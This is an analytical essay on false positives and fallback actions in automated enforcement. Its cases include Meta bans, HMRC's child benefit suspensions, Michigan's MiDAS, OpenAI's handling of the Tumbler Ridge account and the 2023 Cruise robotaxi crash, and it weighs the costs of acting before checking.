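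Meta gives accounts "strikes" for violations, and on Facebook enough strikes lead to temporary suspensions. On Instagram, the only restriction it uses for breaking rules before a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting, which is open only to people with more than 1,000 followers. Many users therefore go from a restriction they won't notice to losing everything in the account. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period, so that users couldn't post but would keep their photos and contacts.

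The published rules were also hard to follow. One Meta page listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another listed it after ten, so users trying to avoid the restriction could not have known which threshold applied.

### Deleted war footage

A platform can classify a video correctly and still cause harm by deleting it. Footage of an execution may break a rule against graphic violence or terrorist propaganda and also be the best evidence of a war crime. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli based partly on execution videos from social media.

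In *"Video Unavailable"*, Human Rights Watch (2020) checked 5,396 pieces of online content that its reports had cited since 2007 and found that 619, about 11%, had disappeared. Some uploaders may have deleted their own posts, so the platforms did not necessarily remove all 619. The figure also excludes videos that platforms deleted before any researcher saw them. Human rights groups can't request copies of these videos because they don't know the videos existed. The number of such deletions has probably grown as automatic detection has become faster.

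Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive where platforms could send such material. Later, in December 2020, the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley released the Berkeley Protocol, which sets standards for collecting and preserving digital evidence. In 2023 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta commit to preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with the competent authorities. Neither step created the archive, and removals continued. When BBC journalists uploaded footage of dead civilians in Ukraine in 2023, Instagram removed three of the four videos within a minute, and YouTube removed the same three about ten minutes later.

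Hiding content from the public and destroying it are separate actions. A platform can hide an execution video from users immediately, which spares viewers and the victim's family, and keep a sealed copy for courts. Keeping copies raises its own problems, including the privacy of the people in them and which governments may ask for access. These problems are a reason to restrict the archive, but they don't justify deleting the only copy.

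### The Tumbler Ridge ban

Doing too little about a flagged account can also cause harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence, and human reviewers looked at it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide.

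O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. OpenAI referred users to the police only if it found "credible and imminent" planning, and reviewers had not found such planning in this case. After the police publicly named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

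O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts several months before the letter, because someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact for Canadian police, detect returning users better and do more to direct people in distress to local support. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not alerting the police.

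OpenAI classified this case correctly under ChatGPT's rules. But a ban mainly protects the service from misuse. It doesn't make a dangerous person less dangerous, and it didn't even keep this person off ChatGPT.

Jung (2026), a South Korean lawyer writing for the news site iNews24, points out that nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were or whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco in April 2026, and thirty more followed in September, along with one from the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that management overruled them. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold and denies that a particular executive was involved.

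### Sending police to harmless people

If companies lower their threshold for referring users to police, officers will visit more people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as novelists or people venting about a boss. Most will find the visit frightening and humiliating, and occasionally it could be much worse. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot dead Andrew Finch, an unarmed man, after a hoax caller reported a killing at his address. The report didn't come from a technology company, but officers who arrive expecting violence are dangerous whoever sent them. People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to bring the police, and some of them will have nobody else to tell.

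The right threshold depends on what happens after the referral. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *e* the chance that a referral prevents it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of sending police to a harmless person. The company should refer the case if *peH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eH*).

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless police visit, and referring someone who would otherwise attack prevents the attack one time in ten. A referral then does more good than harm if the chance of an attack is above about 1%. If a visit by a trained crisis worker works equally often and is a tenth as harmful to an innocent person, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk from some chats. Still, a gentler response makes it reasonable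 to act on weaker evidence, and a company that can only choose between a ban and the police will often have no good option.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no baseline for comparison, although regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. Nobody can judge from the number alone whether the new threshold is a good one. OpenAI would have to find out from the police how many of the people it referred posed a threat and what happened to the rest, and the police may not be willing or legally able to share that information.

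Jung notes that a company may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a privacy claim if it does. A company that looks for dangerous conversations may also bear more legal responsibility than one that never looks, which gives companies a reason not to look.

### Harm from the appeal

Appealing a decision can expose people to new risks, because they often have to hand over sensitive documents. In 2025 an intruder gained access to customer service data belonging to Discord, a chat platform. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the intruder sought a ransom and may have seen photos of government identity documents from about 70,000 users. A contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. This part of the harm fell on users whose age Discord had already questioned, since others had no reason to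 send a photo.

Discord and its contractor, 5CA, dispute which of them is responsible for losing users' passports, though the answer makes little difference to the users. BeyondMachines reports in *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025) that Discord blamed 5CA, while 5CA said its systems had not been compromised and suggested that human error might be the cause.

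The longer a company keeps the documents, the more of them an intruder can take at once. If a company receives 1,000 identity photos a week, an intruder can take 52,000 if it keeps them for a year, but only 1,000 if it deletes them after a week. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, Discord has dropped the contractor and set strict retention and deletion requirements for the firms that now check ages, and its facial age estimates run on the user's own device.

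Other appeals fail before anyone decides them. In a researcher's comment published by the Oversight Board (2026), Meta users describe appeal buttons that did nothing or led to a blank page, and say Meta asked for identity documents and then rejected them. Many of the more than 750 public comments on the Board's first account case made similar complaints. Some people said they had opened a new account to pay for Meta's premium support, and that Meta banned that account too because banned users may not open new ones. The Board's rules don't allow it to hear users' appeals against account bans, so it could not help.

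It is also unclear how much of the work on appeals people do. Constantin writes that Meta said in March 2026 it would give AI more power over appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that expert teams make the final decision on appeals against account bans. Both could be true if software handles most of an appeal and a person approves the result. But a person who only approves results may catch few errors.

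### The case for acting quickly

Platforms can fairly answer that slow or mild action also harms people. In sextortion, a criminal obtains sexual images of someone, often a teenager, and threatens to publish them unless the victim pays. Meta (2026) reported in *Meta Continues Sextortion Crackdown* that it had removed more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. If each account had stayed active until a human reviewed it, some of the people running them would have kept threatening victims. Automatic removal still misses a good deal of harmful content. ANI (2026) reported in *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice* that the Indian government ordered Instagram in July 2026 to take down advertisements promoting child sexual abuse material.

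The journalist in the Oversight Board's case suffered from delay as well. Meta didn't review either bullseye post promptly, and acted only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Meta had already restricted the user's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the threats still came. This is only weak evidence that milder penalties don't work, because those restrictions stopped him from broadcasting live but not from posting.

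These examples support fast action more strongly than permanent action. A platform can suspend an account within seconds and keep its contents until someone has checked the case, which stops the threats as quickly as deletion would. Platforms may reasonably withhold some details from a suspended user, since a real offender could use them to evade detection or destroy evidence elsewhere. But a temporary suspension has to end. If Meta had kept to the one to two days it gave Doak for his appeal, its mistake would have lasted a weekend instead of a summer.

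## Stopping payments before checking the case

When a bank or government agency suspects fraud, it has to decide whether to stop payments before or after investigating. It also has to decide who must prove what, what to conclude if the person doesn't reply, and how payments resume if the suspicion was wrong. These choices largely determine how much harm a false positive causes.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, has made these choices differently in three versions of a scheme to find child benefit claimants who have moved abroad.

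### The 2024 pilot

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. Those who emigrate are supposed to tell HMRC, which may otherwise have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) how HMRC began using Home Office travel data to find claimants who had emigrated without telling it.

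In the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have flown out and stayed away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records and removed 527 people who evidently still had jobs in Britain. Other checks removed 79 more. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask them for proof of residence. If they didn't reply, it ended their payments.

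HMRC found 61% of the 3,656 ineligible. It estimated that the full scheme would return £14 for every £1 spent, whereas the government usually expects at least £3 from work of this kind.

The share found ineligible was originally higher than 61%. In a written answer in November 2025, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson reported that 933 of the 3,656 were eligible, which left 74% ineligible. Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, also defended the scheme as more proportionate than asking every family to reconfirm its claim. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411 eligible claimants, so HMRC had reversed its finding on 478 people, 18% of those it first found ineligible. Most of them had probably asked for a review, since The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported in March 2026 that about 14% of the pilot's ineligible findings had been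 overturned on appeal.

### What changed in 2025

The rollout began in August 2025. HMRC still suspended payments first, but it no longer checked payroll records beforehand. Tomlinson told Parliament that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" this check. According to the National Audit Office, staff had decided at a workshop in May to move it to the end of the process. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements.

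HMRC also replaced its six-page letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, who were probably the majority, with a 14-page letter containing more than 70 questions. It made the change because some people who move to Europe remain entitled to child benefit under the Brexit agreement, and the old letter didn't collect enough information to identify them. But HMRC sent the new letter to everyone who had travelled there, and had not tested it.

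The third change was that the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. This made it more likely that an old trip would count against a family, even if it took place before the child in question was born.

By late October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, since staff suspended each payment by hand. The manual step offered little protection, because staff acted on the travel match without the records most likely to contradict it.

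The travel data recorded people who had planned to fly, whether or not they flew. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman who did not board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. HMRC wrote to ask for return tickets, which people who had never left could not supply, along with bank statements and letters from a school and a doctor. HMRC could have checked its own payroll records much more easily than a family could collect these documents.

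Because HMRC suspended payments first, it also learned about its mistakes late. Calls from affected claimants rose from 403 to 1,131 in the week of 29 September. HMRC realized around the middle of October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 new inquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped at the end of the month, with more than 14,000 further matches waiting.

### Getting the money back

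HMRC then corrected many cases quickly. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check and had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let other claimants confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. It backdated payments for everyone it found eligible.

Even so, about 1,600 families whom HMRC eventually found eligible were still waiting for that decision at the end of December, at least two months after their payments stopped. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long families waited on average. HMRC tracked how many claimants were ineligible and how much money it saved, but had no targets for how it treated the people it investigated.

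HMRC cited low numbers of complaints and compensation payments as signs that claimants had not fared too badly, but the more than 22,500 phone calls it handled are probably a better guide to the trouble it caused. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. That is equivalent to 23p for every family whose payments it had wrongly suspended. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and a parent who has just answered 70 questions to restore a payment may not want to start another claim.

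### How 5% became 38%

In early 2026 the scheme seemed to have found almost no ineligible claimants, but the National Audit Office later put their share at 38%. The table shows how the count changed, with percentages of all 23,794 inquiries.

| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025, as first reported | 14,994 | 1,019 (4.3%) | 7,781 |
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 (4.7%) | about 5,600 |
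| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 (4%) | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026, corrected | 13,700 | 9,600 (40%) | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 (39%) | 100 |

The November figures come from a second written answer by Tomlinson, and the first December figures from the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a hearing with HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks. The other rows come from Marks's (2026) letter to the committee.

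The early percentages were low mainly because HMRC had not yet decided thousands of cases. Eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly, so HMRC closed their cases first. In January and February it closed about 9,500 more cases and found the claimant ineligible in about 8,600 of them, or roughly 90%.

Most of these people had probably never replied. Tomlinson wrote that HMRC was waiting for evidence from the claimants in the cases open in November. Marks told the committee in January that the remaining 5,600 people had not responded to letters or calls and were therefore "deemed to have left the country". Under the rollout's rules, HMRC could end a claim after a month without a reply.

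Neither HMRC nor the National Audit Office has published the number of ineligible claimants who never replied. If none of the 5,600 replied, non-repliers make up about 58% of the 9,600 people found ineligible by February. If nobody HMRC found ineligible in January and February replied, the share is about 90%. The audit report's category "confirmed ineligible" therefore combines people whose evidence showed they had left with people who sent no evidence.

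HMRC had also miscounted. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarizes an earlier letter in which Marks explained that the interim figures wrongly included cases HMRC had assessed but never opened. The corrected number of eligible families at the end of December is about 4,200 lower than the one he had given the committee.

The National Audit Office's figure for April 2026 is 38%, slightly below HMRC's 40%. The auditors counted 9,010 people as ineligible and treated another 507 as undecided because those people had asked for a review. Adding the two gives HMRC's figure of about 9,500.

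On the same basis, the auditors put the pilot's share at 54% rather than 61%, because they included the people the payroll check had removed. HMRC attributes the fall from 54% to 38% to the phone confirmations. The National Audit Office agrees that the confirmations probably made it easier for claimants to pass, so some of the 14,400 claimants classed as eligible may have moved abroad. Both categories contain an unknown number of errors.

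### What silence proves

Not replying to a letter is some evidence that a person has emigrated, because a letter sent to their old address may never reach them. This evidence is weaker if many eligible people also fail to reply.

Suppose 40% of flagged claimants are ineligible and 85% of those never reply. If 5% of the eligible claimants don't reply either, about 92% of those who don't reply are ineligible. But if a long and frightening form puts off 20% of the eligible claimants, the share falls to about 74%. A harder form therefore makes a missing reply weaker evidence of ineligibility, but the agency's records show only that more people failed to prove their claims. The agency won't notice some of these mistakes, because a family that gives up looks the same in its records as one that has left.

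From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to search for people who had received too much in benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarized the former claimants' account of how it worked. The software compared benefit claims with employers' reports of wages. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so a person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using, and allowed ten days for an answer. If the person didn't answer, the software issued a finding of fraud. The state could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

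The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

Someone who has found a job has little reason to keep checking an unemployment account, whether or not they ever cheated. In Michigan, a failure to reply was therefore poor evidence even of an overpayment, and fraud also requires an intention to deceive. HMRC drew a more reasonable conclusion when people didn't reply, and its conclusion was easier to undo. It ended the benefit and might ask for past payments back, but it did not treat an unanswered letter as proof of dishonesty.

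### Bank of America's frozen cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for a dozen American states. Criminals filed false claims and stole money from genuine claimants' cards. When a cardholder reports a missing payment, a bank has to work out whether the cardholder is a victim or a thief.

In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that in autumn 2020 the bank had largely stopped investigating such reports and relied instead on an automated filter with a simple set of warning signs. If the filter flagged someone who had reported stolen money, the bank rejected the report and froze the card. People who reported a theft could therefore lose access to their remaining benefits. Customers often had to spend hours on the phone to restore access, and the bank sent some of them to overwhelmed state agencies. The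 bureau fined the bank $100 million, and a second regulator fined it $125 million. The bank did not admit or deny the findings.

Under American rules, a bank that can't resolve a report of a missing electronic payment within ten business days generally has to credit the disputed amount to the customer while it keeps investigating. The bank therefore normally bears the cost of a slow investigation, which gives it a reason to hurry. It has no such reason under a freeze without a deadline, because the customer goes without the money for as long as the inquiry lasts.

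### The case for stopping the money first

Losses from fraud and error are large enough to justify looking for them. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in child benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits that year, according to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*. The US Government Accountability Office has estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic was lost to fraud, and much of that money will never be recovered.

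The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC continue data matching. The rollout saved an estimated £60 million. The obvious alternative, regularly asking every family to prove its entitlement, would burden millions of people to find a few thousand who aren't entitled. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* quotes Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, calling the scheme "a promising way of reducing fraud and error" despite its "poorly managed" first rollout.

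But an agency can match data without stopping payments first. Suppose a claimant receives *w* pounds a week, the chance that they are ineligible is *p*, and the agency would fail to recover a share *u* of any overpayment. Let *h* be the harm to an eligible family of receiving a week's money late. Suspending first is worthwhile if *puw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means if

*h* < *uwp* / (1 − *p*).

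An average child benefit family receives about £40 a week. Suppose HMRC could recover none of its overpayments, an assumption that favours suspension. In the pilot, 61% of those flagged were ineligible, so suspending first is worthwhile if a week's delay does less than about £63 of harm to an eligible family. This gives some support to HMRC's view that the pilot justified immediate suspension. In the rollout, 39% were ineligible, and the limit falls to about £26. For claimants in Northern Ireland, where only 10% of those flagged were ineligible, it is about £4. If HMRC can recover half of its overpayments, each limit halves.

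A single value of *h*, like the fixed rejection cost in Chow's rule, does not distinguish a family with savings from one that has to borrow at high interest.

Asking first would have cost little in this scheme. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost HMRC about £1.6 million, less than 3% of the £60 million it saved, and it could have tried to recover some of the extra payments. With that extra month, most of the 14,400 eligible families could have replied before losing any money.

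Waiting a month would have cost Bank of America's state clients far more. A false unemployment claim could put weeks of backdated benefits on a card at once, and a thief could withdraw the money within a day or two. A brief freeze on a suspicious card is therefore easier to defend than a brief suspension of child benefit, if someone reviews the case promptly. But unemployment benefits may be a household's only income, so a freeze lasting weeks does much more harm.

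HMRC also suspended payments first to prompt customers to make contact, according to an internal report obtained by The Detail. It probably did, but phone calls and text messages can do the same without taking away anyone's money.

### Bad data or bad treatment

Faults in the data help explain why HMRC picked the wrong families. The best-known fault concerned people in Northern Ireland, many of whom fly from one side of the Irish border and return on the other, where the Home Office doesn't record them. HMRC investigated 826 claimants there and found 744 of them (90%) eligible, but these families make up only about 5% of those whose payments it wrongly suspended.

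HMRC could probably have found this problem in the pilot by comparing the results by region. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which might have been too few to reveal it. But if about 90% of those people had been eligible, compared with 46% in the pilot as a whole, the difference would have been far too large to be due to chance.

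The dropped payroll check accounts for more of the mistakes. HMRC restored payments to 5,327 people after checking payroll records, about 38% of the eligible claimants the National Audit Office found it had suspended. HMRC had evidence in its own files that these people worked in Britain, so poor travel data is not much of an excuse for suspending them.

The payroll check did not clear the remaining 8,829 eligible people. Some may be self-employed or not working, and the check can't help them. Bringing it back would have done little for this group, and the pilot, which also suspended payments first, would probably have stopped their money too. In its announcement of the report, the National Audit Office refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants suspended without warning, which seems to mean only this group. In all, HMRC wrongly suspended payments to more than 14,000 families.

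Most of the financial harm required both a bad match and a bad response to it. HMRC would not have flagged these families if the travel data had been perfect, and even with the poor data, they would have kept their money and only received an annoying letter if HMRC had checked before stopping payments. The Home Office had told HMRC from the start that Home Office records could not settle where someone lived and should only be used to begin an inquiry. HMRC accepted this in principle, but by stopping payments first, it treated the records as reliable until the family proved otherwise.

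Stopping payments before checking the case also caused harms that better data would not have prevented. Someone who had moved abroad but was still entitled to the benefit, for instance under the Brexit agreement, would have lost payments and had to fill in the long form even if every travel record had been correct.

### The 2026 redesign

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with several changes. The travel data now includes ferry and rail journeys, and HMRC checks payroll records first. The scheme now excludes Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland and claims for children born after the absence.

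Claimants who are still under suspicion have a month to reply while their payments continue. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before deciding whether to end the claim. HMRC now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, accepts documents online, and sends the long form only to people who may need it. Someone who never took the flight can sign a declaration saying so and provide some proof of residence. Advice groups had suggested asking people directly whether they had travelled. They also warned that a month can be tight, since HMRC's letters sometimes take weeks to arrive.

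American law already requires something similar in many cases. Since 1988, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act has generally prevented agencies from suspending a federal benefit because of a computer match until they have independently verified the information and given the person notice and a chance to contest it. In its first rollout, HMRC stopped payments without doing either.

HMRC began with 50 new inquiries a week, so a mistake could affect far fewer people before anyone noticed. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 inquiries and closed about 650. It found almost half of the closed cases ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on the first rollout's 39%, but it is too early to tell. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases was 19% in October, 8% in December and 41% in February, as HMRC moved from people who had replied to people who had not.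 The new figure may also rise once HMRC decides the cases of people who never answered. HMRC could estimate how many of them were still living in Britain by tracing a random sample, for example through their children's schools.

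## Stopping and pulling over in vehicles and robots

Driverless cars and robots can cause injuries that can't be undone, whereas HMRC could backdate the benefits it had wrongly suspended. When something goes wrong, these machines often have only seconds to act. Their usual fallback is to stop, sometimes after moving out of the way.

### The minimal risk condition

A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip, for example after a collision or a sensor failure. The term comes from J3016, a guide to automated-driving terms from the engineering society SAE International. In some partly automated cars, the driver can bring the car to this state, but a robotaxi without a driver has to reach it on its own.

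The main choice is between stopping in lane and pulling over. A car that stops in its lane needs little more than working brakes, but other vehicles may hit it or get stuck behind it. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to steer, find a free space and detect what is around it.

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, based this choice partly on how well a car could still drive after a malfunction. The table summarizes the scale it used, which appears in investigation documents that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

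| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Keep working for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually while steering clear of places such as intersections |
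| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in lane |

The worse the fault, the less the car moves before stopping. But the scale measures the condition of the equipment, and a car in perfect condition can still misinterpret its surroundings.

The software had separate rules for collisions. It estimated how serious a collision was from the type of object and which side of the car it hit, then chose a response. This could be an emergency stop or, for a less serious collision, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before stopping.

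Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" doesn't have to be the safest option available. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the stop only has to be intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope. The definition also covers only crashes, so a car that parks across the exit of a fire station can satisfy it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

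At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the Cruise car started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

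Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to work out what the car had done. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman. The Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it sent its first braking command about half a second too late.

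Two errors then made the car move again. The collision software tried to work out which side had been hit from where nearby objects had been just before the impact. By then the woman was so close that the lidar, the laser sensors the software relied on, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision and chose the outermost lane stop.

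The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this choice should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move.

According to Exponent, the car's important mistake was misjudging where the woman was. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have fixed its response. By the time it hit her, the car was no longer consistently classifying her as a pedestrian, but Cruise's collision rules treated every object as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or something similarly large.

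The car had plenty of other evidence that someone might be underneath it. It had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her. Its anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. About two seconds after the car started moving again, a front wheel slipped because her body was holding the car back.

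The software continued the manoeuvre despite this evidence. It had chosen the manoeuvre using inaccurate information about the moment of impact, and it did not have to locate the woman before moving the car. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath.

A second fallback stopped the car. The left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software classified this as a malfunction. The car came to rest three seconds later. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that the car's state called for slowing down gradually, as in state 4 of the table. Without this fallback, the car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. The stop was mostly luck, because the software was responding to an apparent mechanical problem and never detected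 that the car had trapped a person.

Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their guidance.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a minute of blocked traffic does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 100,000. Waiting a minute for someone to check is then worthwhile if the chance that a person is under the car is above 1 in 100,000, provided the check would find them. These numbers are invented, but the chance is surely much higher than 1 in 100,000 after a car has hit something it classified as a possible pedestrian.

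More had to be done after the car stopped. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit someone. A bystander made the call. When the rescuers arrived, they had to ask the remote staff over the car's communication link to keep the car still.

Koopman suspects that the car was so quick to move partly because Cruise had been criticized for cars that repeatedly stalled and blocked streets. That August, a long line of them had clogged San Francisco's North Beach district. A company under pressure to clear lanes has a reason to make its cars pull over promptly, even when waiting a few seconds would be safer.

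### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

Complaints about stalled cars had some merit. In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire close to Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. In summer 2026, San Francisco's emergency crews were still complaining about blocked routes and slower responses, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

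On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). It told the companies to concentrate their resources on fixing the problem and asked to hear their solutions by the end of the month. It rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or miles driven, so it doesn't show how often such interference happens.

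The letter groups together cars that block ambulances, cars that drive into emergency scenes and cars that don't respond to flares or traffic cones, but these problems need different remedies. A car that drives past flares because it hasn't recognized them is still in its main branch, driving as if the road were clear. A car that detects a problem, stops and blocks an ambulance is in its failure branch, and its fallback causes the harm. If a company makes its cars stop more readily when they are unsure, fewer will drive into emergency scenes, but more may block emergency vehicles.

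Many of the problems that Waymo, another robotaxi company, had on freeways in 2026 occurred because its cars failed to recognize a scene. A recall report published by NHTSA describes six events in April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

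In November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. These cars should have stopped or slowed down, and a better way of pulling over would not have helped.

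A car can also recognize a hazard and respond too weakly. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes an empty Waymo car that detected a flooded stretch of road in April 2026. The water may have been too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles.

### Rules in Texas and California

Texas acted before NHTSA sent its letter. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that companies would need licences and emergency response plans, and that the state would supervise their fleets more closely.

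California followed with Senate Bill 1246, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters. Before then, companies had no duty to send help when their cars caused an obstruction, as Conklin noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026). Shortly before the bill became law, Senator Cortese's office said it would give emergency crews an on-site contact and let them have a car disabled, by hand or remotely. The bill also requires companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure and to report how quickly they respond to incidents, according to his office.

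The law also penalizes a company if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that fines can reach $10,000 and that the requirements for remote drivers and local support take effect in 2028.

Under this provision, a company pays no fine if its car blocks an ambulance for 29 minutes. A person whose heart has stopped can die within ten minutes without treatment, and a small fire can spread through a house within half an hour. The company operating the car near Redwood City might also have avoided a fine.

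However, the long threshold has the advantage of not rewarding companies for moving a car within seconds, which is what went wrong in the Cruise crash. A fine that began after about five minutes and rose with every further minute would give a remote operator time to check around the car and still give the company a reason to hurry.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the bill. Its *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argues that the bill would impose rigid requirements just as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was finishing new rules under a 2024 law that also covers emergency response. The objection is reasonable for some details, such as the requirement that remote drivers be in the United States, which has no obvious connection with how quickly a car gets out of the way. It is weaker against the duty to provide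 an on-site contact, because a remote operator can't tow a car that has lost its connection.

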